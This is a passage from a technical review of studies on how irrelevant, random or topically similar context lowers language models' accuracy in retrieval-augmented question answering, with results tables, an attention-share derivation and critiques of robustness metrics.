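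These tests started at one distractor, so they don't show how much accuracy drops when the first one is added. The models also failed most of the five-step problems even with one distractor, so few of those count as problems they could already solve. A better comparison comes from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model that Yang and colleagues trained further on problems of this kind. After training on problems without distractors, its step accuracy was 82.0% on clean problems and 35.9% on problems with distractors, so being able to do the arithmetic didn't protect it from distraction. After training on problems with many distractors, its step accuracy was 82.3% on clean problems and 78.0% on problems with distractors.

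### Meaningless text and current models

The broadest test of recent models is the July 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They used text that couldn't possibly be evidence, made of pseudo-words such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", which are random strings of three to eight letters. They made ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each and put them in front of questions from four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
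- GPQA-Diamond, difficult multiple-choice science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many fields
- SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions

They gave eight models up to 500 questions from each benchmark, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times with the pseudo-words and 20 times without.

Average accuracy mostly stayed about the same. It changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark for GPT-5.5 and by at most 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA.

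Results on individual questions changed much more. Instability, the average size of these changes, reached 13.6% for Gemini on GPQA. On the same benchmark, Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on its worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 53.2 points. In one SimpleQA example, GPT-5.4 correctly answered that Liverpool came second in its 2018–19 Champions League group. With pseudo-words before the question, it answered Napoli, though the prompt contained nothing else about football.

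We can also use these figures to estimate how many correct answers each model lost. Instability is the average gain plus the average loss, and the average change is the gain minus the loss, so the loss is half the difference between the two. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, instability was 4.6 and the average change was −2.1, so the loss was about 3.4 points. Its accuracy without context was 81.2%, so it lost roughly 4% of its correct answers. The table gives the same calculation for SimpleQA, the benchmark closest to the factual questions people ask a RAG system.

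| Model | Accuracy without context (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Loss in worst tenth (points) | Share of correct answers lost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.4 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 | 15% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 19.5 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 | 13% |
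| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.1 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 | 13% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives losses of 1% (GPT-5.5) to 8% (Mistral-Large-3) of correct answers. These shares are approximate because they depend on the correction for random variation and include questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Still, Mistral-Large-3 lost about a fifth of its correct answers on SimpleQA while its average fell by less than two points. GPT-5.5's loss on either benchmark is small enough to call graceful, but Mistral-Large-3's loss on SimpleQA is closer to catastrophic, at least for people who ask the affected questions.

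Random variation does not explain the results. Zhang and colleagues subtracted noise, which accounted for nearly half of GPT-5.5's raw instability of 4.6% on MMLU-Pro. They also used half the runs to identify the worst tenth of questions, then measured the loss on those questions in the other half. On MMLU-Pro, the loss was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 51.8 for Mistral-Large-3, close to their main estimates of 26.2 and 47.3.

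### Which questions change

Irrelevant text tends to affect the same questions across a single model's runs, but different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the per-question changes had an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of one model's runs and 0.00 between two models. Testing one model therefore barely helps predict which questions another will get wrong.

A model's uncertainty predicted to some extent which questions' answers would change, as the theory in the previous section would suggest, but ambiguous wording didn't. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much the correctness of a model's answers varied without context. Its correlation with the size of the change was initially 0.66, but fell to 0.21 when they used separate runs to measure uncertainty and the change. With so few runs, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of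 only about 0.43, so the real correlation is probably higher than 0.21. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

They also used a language model to classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On the questions where the pseudo-words lowered accuracy, 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, and 96% of those on SimpleQA were wrong facts.

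### Kind and length of text, and stages of training

Other kinds of text had similar effects. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with pseudo-words, random tokens, random webpages, and a chat history of unrelated questions and answers from the same benchmark. The chat history caused the most instability, they think because it looked most like the task. Pseudo-words did the most harm to the worst-hit questions on MMLU-Pro but the least on SimpleQA. Different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation between kinds of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

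Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable instability. The damage to GPT-5.4's worst-hit questions kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the per-question changes from 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those from 100, but at only 0.08 with those from 10,000. Trimming a prompt may therefore improve the answers to some questions and worsen others.

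The results on training fit poorly with the idea that pretraining protects the model. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Instability grew during pretraining as the model got better at the task, perhaps partly because a model that is still guessing has few right answers to lose. It rose again during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), although accuracy barely changed at that stage, and again during training on people's preferences between answers.

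In two other open models, the finished chat version also lost more than the pretrained version. The loss in the worst tenth rose from 13.7 points to 21.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma-4-12B. These tests measured the probability of the correct option instead of sampling answers. If later training makes a model's probabilities more extreme, the same effect from irrelevant text would produce a larger measured loss, so some of the increase may come from the method.

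### Larger losses in reasoning models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in seven reasoning models released in 2025. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, covers 11 datasets and adds a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative" to each question. A hard negative is a text that a language model wrote to go with the question without helping to answer it.

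The paper calls the damage catastrophic and reports a drop of up to 80%. That figure comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down almost by itself. This model's score on a customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is 45% instead of 81% with hard negatives, and 25% instead of 64% with random documents.

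Random documents lowered stronger models' scores less, though the drop wasn't always small. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.2% to 75.3%, a loss of 2.9 points, close to the 2.1 points it lost to pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' test. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4% to 72.0%. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition maths problems, both models lost about six points, or roughly two problems.

In Lee and colleagues' results on BBQ, a test of social bias, adding random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 87.0%. With hard negatives, the scores fell to 60.5% and 33.7%. The paper cites these hard-negative scores as evidence for its claim that random text alone makes models misbehave.

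### Does longer reasoning help?

Zhang and colleagues found that when the added text was meaningless, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low sharply reduced both its instability and the loss on its worst-hit questions. Going from medium to high didn't reduce that loss further. At the high setting, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, also improved when the prompt told it to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, the loss in its worst tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because step-by-step reasoning helps less with recalling a fact than with correcting a calculation.

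Gema and colleagues found cases where longer reasoning hurts performance. Their prompts begin with something like "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but the prompts include one to five distractors before the question, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code.

On the version with probabilities, every model scored close to 100% with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable, and on the Python version it rose with more reasoning when the researchers set how much the model reasoned.

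DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a confused model may write more. When the researchers told the models how much to reason, R1's drop disappeared but Claude Opus 4's remained, so the evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for Claude.

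In another of their tests, which involved predicting students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 away from a sensible prior. Without reasoning, its predictions mostly followed hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. Other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B got better with more reasoning.

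Prior knowledge can also cause the error. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One included the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the answer required was just the number of rooms. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the researchers set how much the models reasoned, adding irrelevant text tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the added text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

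The studies may disagree about longer reasoning because they use different distractors. Pseudo-words give a model nothing to reason about, so extra steps mostly catch mistakes. Probabilities and code look like part of the problem, and in the reasoning that Gema and colleagues examined, models kept returning to them and tried to use everything in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more and were less accurate when distractors resembled the question more closely, but longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers. This explanation is tentative because none of the three studies varied both the resemblance and the amount of reasoning in a controlled way. If it is right, reasoning will help less in RAG than the results with pseudo-words suggest, because a retriever selects text that resembles the question.

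## Which passages distract, and how many it takes

Several experiments test passages like those a search returns, under controlled conditions where the researchers choose every passage in the prompt and vary only its kind or number. Most of them always include a gold passage, so the baseline is the score with the gold passage alone. A fall below that baseline means that the other passages got in the way of reading the evidence, which is a different failure from losing an answer the model already knew. (The next section covers searches that may return no gold passage at all.)

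### Passages close to the question do more harm

One of these studies does start from what the model already believes. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, first asked models questions without any documents, then checked whether irrelevant text changed their answers. One question was "In what city was Julius Erving born?", about an American basketball player from New York. They prepared three grades of irrelevant text:

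- Unrelated text is a passage about someone else that scores highly in a search, such as one about a man named Bonaparte who lived in Baltimore.
- Partially related text joins a passage about Erving that doesn't give his birthplace to an introduction to Baltimore.
- Related text, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, connects Erving to Baltimore without claiming he was born there. One version describes a memorable game he played in the city.

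In one example, a model was asked where Erving was born. Given a passage about Bonaparte, it answered that the passage didn't include his birthplace and gave New York from memory. Given a passage about a memorable game, it incorrectly answered Baltimore. Across the tests, related but irrelevant text misled models more often than unrelated text, and adding more irrelevant text made models worse at identifying what was relevant. Irrelevant text affected models least when they could answer freely instead of in a fixed format.

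The related passages resembled the questions about as closely as the best match from Wikipedia did, so a real retriever could easily return text like this. But they also steer the reader towards one wrong city, so they are on the border between topical distractors and misleading passages.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) compared topical distractors with random passages when the prompt also contained a gold passage. They tested four small models on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. The topical distractors were the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer, and the random passages came from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives Llama-2-7B's accuracy, in percent, with the gold passage either right next to the question or as far from it as possible.

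| Added passages | Topical, gold next to question | Topical, gold furthest away | Random, gold next to question | Random, gold furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 31.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 23.5 | 55.9 | 34.7 |

Topical distractors degraded performance more than random passages in both positions. The position of the gold passage mattered about as much as the kind of passage around it.

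### Random passages that seemed to help

The study is best known for the results in the fourth column. With the gold passage next to the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama-2's accuracy slightly above its score with the gold passage alone. MPT-7B improved more, from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, but Falcon-7B only got worse. In one example, a model given only the gold passage answered "Han Solo" when asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. With two random passages added in front, it correctly answered Lando Calrissian.

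The paper's headline gain of 35% is relative. In a test where the gold passage was not guaranteed to be included, adding 15 random passages to four search results raised Llama-2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text might stop the model's attention from collapsing onto a few tokens, but they did not reach a firm explanation.

An accuracy of 56% is low for a model whose context contains the answer. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, tracing much of the problem to the prompt. The model was told to answer in at most five tokens, or with "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software cut off every answer after 15 tokens and didn't use the conversation format designed for chat models.

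A replication study reproduced the original gains from adding random passages, then changed the setup one piece at a time. The problem was clearest with Llama-3-8B, which in the original setup scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. Without the random passages, nearly three quarters of its outputs were blanks, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instructions. Adding the passages raised the score mainly by preventing these outputs.

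Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, raised the token limit from five to 100, and removed the NO-RES option. Accuracy with the gold passage alone rose to 81.3% for Llama-2 and to between 85.7% and 87.1% for four newer small models. Adding 14 random passages now lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, random passages still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.2 points, but the effect no longer looks like a good reason to add random text.

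The retest covered only random passages. The table's losses from topical distractors came from the same faulty prompt, so they may also be too large.

### A score for distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, provide a better estimate, along with a way to score individual passages. They give a model a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to answer from the passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE". The passage's distracting effect is

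DE(*p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*).

A score of 0 means the model is certain to recognise that the passage has no answer, and a score of 1 means it is certain to try to answer anyway. The score takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and does not generate any text. However, a model may also fail to abstain because it knows the answer and ignores the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, because this problem should affect those passages similarly.

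An experiment on Natural Questions tested whether the score predicts a loss of accuracy by placing passages next to a gold passage. Weak passages scored below 0.2, and hard passages scored above 0.8. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over both orders of the passages.

| Model | Gold only | Gold and weak distractor | Gold and hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
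| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowers scores by 6 to 12 points, even when the answer is also in the prompt. That is somewhat less than the 13.6 points Llama-2 lost to one topical distractor under the old prompt. Larger models lose less, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights reduced Llama's loss by less than a point.

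Some of the hard passages supply a wrong answer, so they aren't purely irrelevant. Besides search results, the candidates included passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to mention a wrong answer while denying it or calling it uncertain. One said it was a popular misconception that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, though the gold passage named the right one and a careful reader would not take the other passage as evidence for *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

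### Why better retrievers return worse distractors

Irrelevant passages that a search ranked higher were more distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top results more carefully, made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first irrelevant result after reranking was the most distracting of all the candidates for 52% of questions (including ties), compared with 41% without reranking. Claude's passages that were merely on a related topic were the most distracting for 12%.

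Better retrievers tend to return more distracting irrelevant passages. An irrelevant passage reaches the top only if the retriever scores it like an answer. A crude retriever gives high scores to passages that share a few words with the question, which a language model can easily ignore. A better retriever filters those out, so the irrelevant passages it still returns look much more like answers and tend to mislead the language model. Cuconasu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained on near misses. One such distractor lowered Llama-2's accuracy to 40.7%, compared with 42.8% for one from their usual retriever.

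A better retriever finds the gold passage more often, so it can improve the system overall, but the irrelevant passages it still returns are more distracting.

Models also largely agree on which passages are distracting. The rank correlation of the scores between pairs of the seven models in the table ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. With the pseudo-words in the previous section, by contrast, one model's errors were almost no help in predicting another's. Meaningless text seems to affect each model differently, whereas a plausible near miss misleads most of them.

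### Varying the number of topical distractors

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how accuracy falls as topical distractors replace less harmful text in a prompt of fixed length. Each prompt contained a gold passage and enough other passages to reach a length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, with each of these other passages about 100 to 150 tokens long. The topical distractors came from a Wikipedia search, and GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the prompt was either a repeated filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue…") or random Wikipedia passages. They shuffled all the passages and tested 12 proportions of topical distractors from 0% to 100%, with 200 questions for each combination.

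The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA (about less famous people and things) and HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts). The table shows percentage accuracy on Natural Questions with 128,000 tokens and the repeated filler.

| Model | No topical distractors | 1% | 10% | 100% | Drop ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
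| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the share of the total loss that occurs in the first tenth of the range:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%).

If every distractor did equal harm, the first tenth would cause a tenth of the damage, a ratio of 0.1. Gao and colleagues report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in this setting, but the ratio calculated from their accuracy figures is 0.63. The text may name the wrong model, since 0.58 matches Llama-3.1-8B. Either way, the first tenth of the distractors causes more than half the damage.

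The drop ratio does not measure the size of the accuracy loss. On TriviaQA, the first 10% of topical distractors cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.0% to 41.0%, but cut Qwen3-Next-80B's only from 99.5% to 95.5%. The larger model's decline was also more even on some datasets, with a drop ratio of 0.22 on PopQA. With 200 questions per score, random error is typically two to three points, so ratios based on small total losses are unreliable.

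A prompt of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,000 of these passages, so 10% of them is about 100 topical distractors, far more than most RAG systems retrieve. At 4,000 tokens, 10% is about three. On Natural Questions, those three distractors lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3-Next-80B's by 1.5, but did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's.

### Why the first distractors take the most attention

Gao and colleagues explain the steep initial drop through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. To process a token, each attention head (one of many parallel units) gives every earlier token a score called a logit. It then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which produces weights that add up to one.

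Consider a prompt with one gold passage and *N* distractors, all equally long. A fraction *p* of the distractors are topical and the rest are filler. Suppose every token in the gold passage has logit *g*, every token in a topical distractor has logit *h*, and every filler token has logit *f*. Because the passages have equal lengths, the number of tokens per passage cancels out. Ignoring the question and instructions, the gold passage's share of attention is

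A(*p*) = *e*^g / (*e*^g + *N p e*^h + *N*(1 − *p*) *e*^f).

Dividing the top and bottom by *e*^g gives

A(*p*) = 1 / (1 + *N*[*p e*^−(g−h) + (1 − *p*) *e*^−(g−f)]).

Only the differences between logits matter. The denominator grows linearly with *p*, so its reciprocal falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

If the gold passage has a logit of 9, each topical distractor 8 and each filler passage 1, their weights before division by the total are *e*⁹ ≈ 8,103, *e*⁸ ≈ 2,981 and *e*¹ ≈ 2.7. When all 100 distractors are filler, the gold passage's share is 8,103 / (8,103 + 272), or 0.97.

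| Topical distractors among the 100 | Gold passage's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The first ten topical distractors cause about 80% of the total loss of attention. The next ninety have little left to take.

The lemma printed in the paper uses the total number of distractor tokens where this version uses the number of passages. The printed lemma in effect treats the gold passage as a single token, so it overstates the competition from distractors by a factor of 100 or more. The general shape of the curve is the same because the error multiplies both kinds of distractor equally.

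To see whether real models have such gaps, Gao and colleagues measured the logits in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the 1–2% of attention heads that do most to find relevant text. The gold passage's logit was about 7 to 10 above the filler's but only 2 to 3 above the topical distractors'. On average, the distractors' logit was 5.83 above the filler's, so a token in a topical distractor drew about *e*^5.83 ≈ 340 times as much attention as a filler token.

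As the share of topical distractors rises, accuracy falls much less than attention to the gold passage. With 1,000 distractors and gaps from the middle of the measured ranges (2.5 for topical distractors and 8.5 for others), the formula gives the gold passage 0.83 of the attention when no distractors are topical, 0.11 when 10% are, and 0.01 when all are. The model's accuracy on Natural Questions at those three levels was 87.0%, 72.5% and 62.0%. It evidently doesn't need to put most of its attention on the gold passage to answer correctly. It may also answer some questions from memory, a possibility that remains open because the study's tables include no scores without context.

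Sharpening attention by dividing all logits by 0.9 didn't help either. This widens the gaps between logits, and in the worked example it would raise the gold passage's share of attention at 10% distractors from 0.21 to 0.23. But when Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors, probably because the model was trained with unscaled logits.

### The number of distractors matters more than their proportion

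The formula also suggests that the number of topical distractors matters much more than their proportion of the context. Deleting the 90 filler passages from the example with 10 topical distractors greatly raises that proportion, but the gold share stays at 0.21.

The accuracy tables allow a rough test of this. A 4,000-token prompt made up entirely of topical distractors contains about as much topical text as a 128,000-token prompt in which they make up 3%. If only the amount of topical text matters, the two prompts should give similar scores. Qwen3-Next-80B's scores were similar, differing by at most five points on any of the four datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's were also within five points, except on HotpotQA, where it scored 9.5 points lower with the longer prompt. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 21 to 28 points lower with the longer prompt, so the repeated filler, or the length itself, also reduced its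 accuracy substantially.

### Separating length from content

Gao and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on context length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du and colleagues, found that a longer context can lower accuracy even when the model finds the right passage. *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, found that distractors do more harm as the context grows.

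In the same paper's tests without topical distractors, the effect of adding filler varied greatly by model. When the repeated filler grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on any dataset. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1 to 4 points on three datasets but 16.5 points on HotpotQA, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 to 16.5 points on all four.

Random passages can also reduce accuracy more than filler of the same length. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0% on Natural Questions with the repeated filler and 44.5% with random Wikipedia passages. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 91.5% with either, but random passages lowered its HotpotQA accuracy from 90.0% to 69.0%. The losses that Mazuryk and colleagues measured with 14 random passages may therefore not stay small with a thousand, particularly when a question requires several facts.

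Developers often filter search results before the model reads them, which both removes distractors and shortens the prompt. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started one series of prompts at 131,000 tokens, with 80% topical distractors and 20% random passages, and removed topical distractors in steps until 27,000 tokens remained. They started the other series with the opposite mix and removed random passages instead.

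Accuracy rose almost equally in both series as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. They diverged only in the last step, when the share of topical distractors was 3% in the first series and 97% in the second. In a third experiment, the topical share stayed at 20%, 50% or 80% as the prompts got shorter. Accuracy rose again, and the share made little difference.

They conclude that partial filtering helps mostly by shortening the prompt. The second series is good evidence for this, because accuracy improved even though the amount of topical text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. The third experiment is weaker evidence, because shortening the prompt while keeping the share constant also removes most of the topical distractors. Neither experiment included Qwen3-Next-80B, which barely reacted to repeated filler and so might gain less from shorter prompts.

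Gao and colleagues recommend keeping topical distractors out of the prompt by favouring precise retrieval over finding every possibly useful passage. This makes sense if it reduces the number of distractors. But Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a more precise retriever still returns are the most distracting ones, and neither study measured the net effect of having fewer but more distracting passages.

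### Whole documents and newer models

Developers increasingly give models whole documents instead of short passages. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested how extra documents affect accuracy on 270 questions about reports, papers, manuals and other long documents. Each prompt contained the document with the answer, either alone or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages. The added documents were either on the same topic or random. The random ones were topical distractors taken from other questions, which kept the two groups similar in style and length. The table gives accuracy in percent.

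| Model | Source alone | 2 topical | 2 random | 4 topical | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Adding four topical documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points and grok-4.3's by 6.2, both statistically significant losses. Gemini-3.5-flash's score hardly changed. The losses are modest given that the documents more than tripled the length of the typical prompt.

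Only gpt-5-mini's scores differed clearly between topical and random documents, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. Length could partly explain that difference, because the prompts with topical documents were 6% to 11% longer. Luo and colleagues ran each test once and describe the result as directional. The prompt told the models to use only the documents, so the test doesn't show whether prior knowledge would have helped them.

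### Gradual and abrupt losses

Random passages mostly degrade performance only slightly. With a sensible prompt, 14 of them lowered small models' scores by less than three points, and four random documents lowered the newer models' scores in *MUDDLE* by less than four. The large losses occurred with about a thousand random passages, in Qwen2.5-7B and on HotpotQA.

Topical distractors tend to cause an abrupt loss that then levels off, but the size of the loss varies widely. Qwen3-Next-80B lost between 4 and 14 points, depending on the dataset, to the first hundred or so distractors, which is hard to call catastrophic for so many. Qwen2.5-7B had a loss that does seem catastrophic, dropping 18 points on TriviaQA with about ten distractors in a 128,000-token prompt. With fewer passages, the evidence is mixed. One carefully chosen hard distractor can lower scores by 6 to 12 points, but a few ordinary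 topical ones in a 4,000-token prompt lower most models' scores much less.

Retrieval can still be better than no context even when distractors greatly reduce accuracy. In the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B answered 11% of questions correctly without any passages. Its lowest score with a gold passage was 18%, when the passage had 18 topical distractors around it. MPT-7B did worse than its baseline in one case, falling from 12% with no passages to 10% with the gold passage in the middle of eight topical distractors, although the faulty prompt may be partly to blame.

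## Real search results and the answers a model already knew

In a working RAG system, the search returns a mix of gold passages, distractors and errors, and the user needs answers at least as good as the model would give without retrieval. The studies that test this directly seem to contradict each other. One finds that models meet this standard in over 80% of cases, while another finds that a 7-billion-parameter model loses half the correct answers it gave without retrieval. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count results.

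### Three measures of robustness

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA (a set whose answers combine facts from several sources). They split a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia into 20 million chunks and searched it with the retrievers BM25, which matches words, and BGE, which compares vectors. Each model answered every question with no chunks, then with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The chunks were given in the retriever's order, in reverse and at random. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers.

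Let f(*q*, *k*, *o*) be the score on question *q* with *k* chunks in order *o*, and f(*q*, 0) the score with no chunks. In each formula below, *Z* is the number of cases in the sum, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which retrieval does at least as well as no retrieval:

NDR = (1/*Z*) Σ_q Σ_k Σ_o **1**[f(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ f(*q*, 0)].

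Retrieval size robustness compares each number of chunks with all the smaller ones, leaving out zero:

RSR = (1/*Z*) Σ_q Σ_(i>1) Σ_o **1**[f(*q*, *k*ᵢ, *o*) ≥ f(*q*, *k*ⱼ, *o*) for every *j* < *i*].

A model that answers correctly with 5 chunks but wrongly with 10 and 25 fails at both 10 and 25.

Retrieval order robustness uses the standard deviation σ of the scores across the three orders:

ROR = (1/*Z*) Σ_q Σ_k (1 − 2σ_o[f(*q*, *k*, *o*)]).

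If answers are graded as either right or wrong, a case scores 1 when all three chunk orders give the same result and about 0.06 when one differs. An ROR of 90% therefore means that chunk order changed the result in roughly 11% of cases.

### Generally robust, with losses underneath

All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy rose as Cao and colleagues added chunks, even though many of the later chunks must have been useless. Models also usually did better with retrieval than without it. The exceptions included Command R+ on Natural Questions and Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA with the vector search.

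The order of the chunks had little effect on average accuracy. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top result first, and the other models did best with it last, next to the question.

Average scores stayed steady while results on individual questions improved or worsened, as with the pseudo-words in an earlier section. Cao and colleagues illustrate this by taking the best answer a model gave to each question across different numbers of chunks. The gap between this hypothetical score and the real one widens as the number of chunks grows, but part of the gap is automatic because each additional number of chunks tested gives the model another attempt.

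The standard prompt told models to ignore the chunks if they lacked the answer, and not to refuse. Cao and colleagues also tried two more elaborate strategies. In OwnKnow, the model first answered without retrieval, then answered again with that draft and the chunks in its prompt. This consistently made models more robust but seemed to lower the best accuracy they could reach, possibly because the draft anchors the model to its wrong answers as well as its right ones. In S2A, the model first selected the relevant chunks, then answered from those alone. This didn't improve robustness, perhaps because real searches return distractors that are hard to recognise.

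### A high rate can go with heavy losses

The no-degradation rate has a property that makes it easy to misread. If answers are either right or wrong, retrieval can only make things worse on a known question, so

1 − NDR = (share of questions known) × (share of known questions lost).

A model that answers 20% of questions correctly without retrieval, and gets half of those wrong with it, has an NDR of 90%. So does a model that starts at 80% and gets an eighth of those wrong. A model that always answers wrongly gets a perfect score on all three measures.

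In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored as more robust than the 70B version, mainly because the larger model answered more questions correctly without context and so had more correct answers to lose. Mistral-Large failed to preserve its no-context performance on about 14% of questions, and its accuracy fell below its no-context baseline. If it could answer two thirds of the questions without context, that 14% would be 21% of the questions it could already answer.

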